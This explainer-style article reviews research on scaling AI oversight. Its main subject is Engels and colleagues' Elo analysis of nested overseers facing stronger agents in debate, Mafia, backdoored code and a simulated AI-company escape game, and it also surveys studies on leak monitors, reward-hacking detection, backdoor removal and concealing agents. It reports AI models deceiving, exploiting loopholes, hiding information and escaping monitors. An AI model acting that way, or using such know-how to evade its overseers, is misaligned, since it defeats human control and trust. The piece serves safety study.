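| Overseer, 200 points | 24.0% | 25.0% | 16.8% |
| Overseer, 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| Overseer, 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

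If a contest between an overseer and an agent of the same level is even or favours the agent, one step is best. Splitting the gap can't help, because the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, however small. Nested oversight becomes useful only when the overseer would comfortably beat an agent of its own level.

When the overseer has a very large advantage, the best number of steps has a simple formula. Failures are then so rare that the chain's chance of failing is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the chance of failing at each, or *n* × 10^((b + Δ/n)/400). This is smallest when

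n = Δ × ln(10) / 400

or about one step for every 174 points. A gap of 1,500 points gives 8.6, so nine steps are best. Chains with unequal steps might do better, but the researchers didn't try them.

They conclude that a larger gap in general capability makes oversight easier, but only if the final agent's lead in the contest stays fixed. Suppose the final agent leads the first overseer by 400 points at the contest. If the final agent is also 400 points more capable in general, an agent at the overseer's general level would match the overseer at the contest. If the final agent is 800 points more capable, an agent at the overseer's level would be 400 points behind the overseer at the contest, and a chain of oversight could start with that easy step. In practice, a more capable agent usually has more contest skill as well, and with the slopes from the four contests, oversight success generally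 fell as the gap grew.

### Success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines for each contest and calculated how well the best chain would do against an agent 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Contest | Chance that the best chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code with hidden flaws | 10.0% |
| Simulated AI company | 9.4% |
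| Even contest with slopes of 1 | 9.1% |

The figures differ slightly between versions of the paper, and one version gives 51.4% for debate and 9.8% for the simulation. At a gap of around 1,000 points, the estimates are close to zero.

Debate's 51.7% success rate looks far better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right in 50% of debates, so the chain as a whole barely beats guessing. If the chain has two steps, each judgment must still be much better than chance, because each step would need to succeed about 72% of the time to give 51.7% overall.

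The other three estimates are all near 9.1%, the expected score of any player who trails by 400 Elo points, but this is a coincidence, and a different starting overseer would change the figures. With general capability in place of the contest rating, the Elo formula gives 9.1% only if both slopes are 1, neither side has a built-in advantage and the chain has a single step. None of the contests meets all three conditions. In the code contest, the overseer starts ahead but ends up behind because the agent's slope is steep. In the simulation, the agent's slope is close to zero, so the capability gap has little effect. The monitor would do almost as badly against an AI of its own level, because the AI usually escapes regardless of which model plays that role.

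The Mafia estimate may be too low. The fitted lines predict that villagers catch the mafia member in at most 13.5% of games. If they ignored the discussion and expelled a random player each day, they would succeed in 38% of games that open with a day and 47% of games that open with a night. The Elo formula sets no minimum win rate above zero, so a line extended far enough will predict near-certain defeat for the villagers even where random voting does better. However, a very persuasive mafia player might lead villagers to vote worse than they would at random.

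The lines extend well beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models on the published list are 274 Arena points apart, so no contest had a gap of 400. A chain would use smaller gaps at each step, but its later steps would still involve models stronger than any in the experiment. The calculation also assumes that no curve levels off before then, which ignores the third phase of the researchers' own theory.

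Even a much higher success rate would be low by the standards of reactors and aircraft, particularly if each new generation of models requires another round of oversight. Engels and colleagues propose measuring how long it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to one half. If each round has a 90% chance of success, this takes between six and seven rounds.

### How far the assumptions hold

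Arena ratings are a rough measure of general capability, and they predicted models' strength in GENSTRAT's card games only moderately well. Random errors in the ratings make the fitted slopes shallower than the true ones. But they affect the overseer's and agent's slopes in the same way, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either slope alone.

Engels and colleagues also used prompts, rather than training, to make the models deceive. This let them test commercial models that outsiders can't retrain, but they acknowledge that a model trained to deceive might be considerably better at it. That would raise the agents' ratings, and it could also make their slopes steeper if stronger models benefit more from the training.

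The simulation depends on its narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the models taking part. If the narrator can't tell a good escape plan from a mediocre one, stronger models will have little chance to show their skill, and the agent's curve will be flat for that reason alone. Limiting each side to five actions and telling the narrator to be strict hardly changed the results.

Referees can also be confident and wrong. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) had two leading models judge whether a test for monitors was fair, and both approved all 40 parts. A simple statistical check then found a bias. In 25 of 28 pairs of values, the one that monitors were meant to flag was the larger or the later, so a monitor could have picked it without any real evidence. Correcting this bias removed three of the original findings.

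The product formula assumes that the steps in a chain are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they note that links between steps could make errors build up or cancel out. A flaw that one overseer misses might weaken the next overseer, which would make the chain less likely to succeed than the formula gives. But if the same circumstances tend to make all the steps succeed or all of them fail, the chain is more likely to succeed. For example, two steps that each have a 70% chance of success both succeed 49% of the time if they are independent, and 70% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

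The opposite applies when several overseers check the same agent and only one has to catch it, because extra checks add little if the overseers all tend to miss the same things. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly warns that treating related findings in AI safety research as independent makes a safety assessment overconfident.

Finally, the models in the experiment date from early 2025 or before. By September 2026 the best model on Arena was rated about 130 points above the strongest of them, although part of that difference may come from changes in the pool of models. Later models might follow the same straight lines, reach the top of the curve or differ in ways that general capability doesn't capture.

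### Evidence from other forms of oversight

Other experiments also found that a stronger agent is harder to check, including when it isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models mark solutions written by 15 models. Markers rejected weak models' wrong answers more easily than strong models', because the weak models' answers more often contained obvious errors such as contradictions. Engels and colleagues' agents may also have gained some of their advantage by making fewer obvious errors, which takes no special talent for deceit.

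*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) also varied the overseer's size. The overseers read the written reasoning of eight models that had learned to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch. Among three Qwen2.5 overseers with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were better at detecting the cheating, but the 72B model was only slightly better than the 14B one. The overseer in the code contest also gained little from extra capability.

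Panfilov and colleagues (2025) likewise found that when one model tries to get another to break its safety rules, the attacker's success rate varies with the gap between the two models' benchmark scores.

Xu's experiment suggests that an overseer's capability can matter much less than what it knows and what it has been told to check. Nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, read conversations in which an assistant gave a customer personal information that sometimes belonged to another customer. Xu scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean answers they approved, so guessing gives 50%.

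No monitor can detect a leak that looks exactly like a clean answer. If one customer's address replaces another's, for instance, either could be correct. Xu expresses the limit as

highest possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different leaks and clean answers look. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. At 0 the models scored about 50%, as they had to. At 1, the leaked value was always of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program got every case right, while the models averaged only 60.9%.

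More capable models were not clearly better at this. The rank correlation between capability and results was 0.15, but with only nine models, only a strong relationship would be detectable. Simple instructions helped much more. When Xu told the models to check that the value was the right type, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

The models needed more information to catch leaks of the right type. They stayed at chance when Xu asked them to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different. They scored 90.0% when they saw the result of rerunning the request with different data and had a rule for comparing the two answers. Six models that saw the correct value from the customer's record scored 100% with a comparison rule and 68.2% without one.

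Xu's leaks came from a program, not an agent trying to hide them, so these results don't contradict the slopes in Engels and colleagues' contests. They do show that an overseer can fail at a task well within its ability, and that better access and clearer procedures may cost less than a more capable overseer.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, found something similar when removing a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The models were Qwen2.5 at five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. When Canale knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour. Ordinary safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

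In a review of earlier work, Canale also cautions against applying a single law to all risks. He cites Engels and colleagues' finding that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap grows, but also describes an experiment with the opposite trend. Researchers trained Llama 3 models under the supervision of a lie detector that caught 99% of lies. Undetected deception fell from 34% with the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% with the 405-billion-parameter one. The trend held reliably only if the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

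Catching an agent is also not enough if someone else has to act on the warning. In Coffey, Odoi and colleagues' *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), one model sold another a used car with an asking price of $12,600. Only the seller knew that the transmission was failing and that a replacement would cost about $6,000, and it had instructions to keep this quiet. A third model, with 2 billion parameters, compared the seller's private reasoning with its messages and warned the buyer when it noticed concealment. Some sellers had more than 100 times as many parameters as this monitor.

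The warnings made buyers more likely to walk away. But weaker buyers often couldn't turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and some accepted a bad deal anyway. Telling the seller about the monitor changed its behaviour but didn't end the concealment. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the monitor's warnings by hand for false alarms, but they didn't measure how much concealment it missed, so we can't tell its overall success rate from this experiment.

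The small monitor could read the seller's reasoning, which made up for much of the difference in ability. Overseers may not keep that advantage. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI models possible to monitor are weakening in newer models, some faster than expected.
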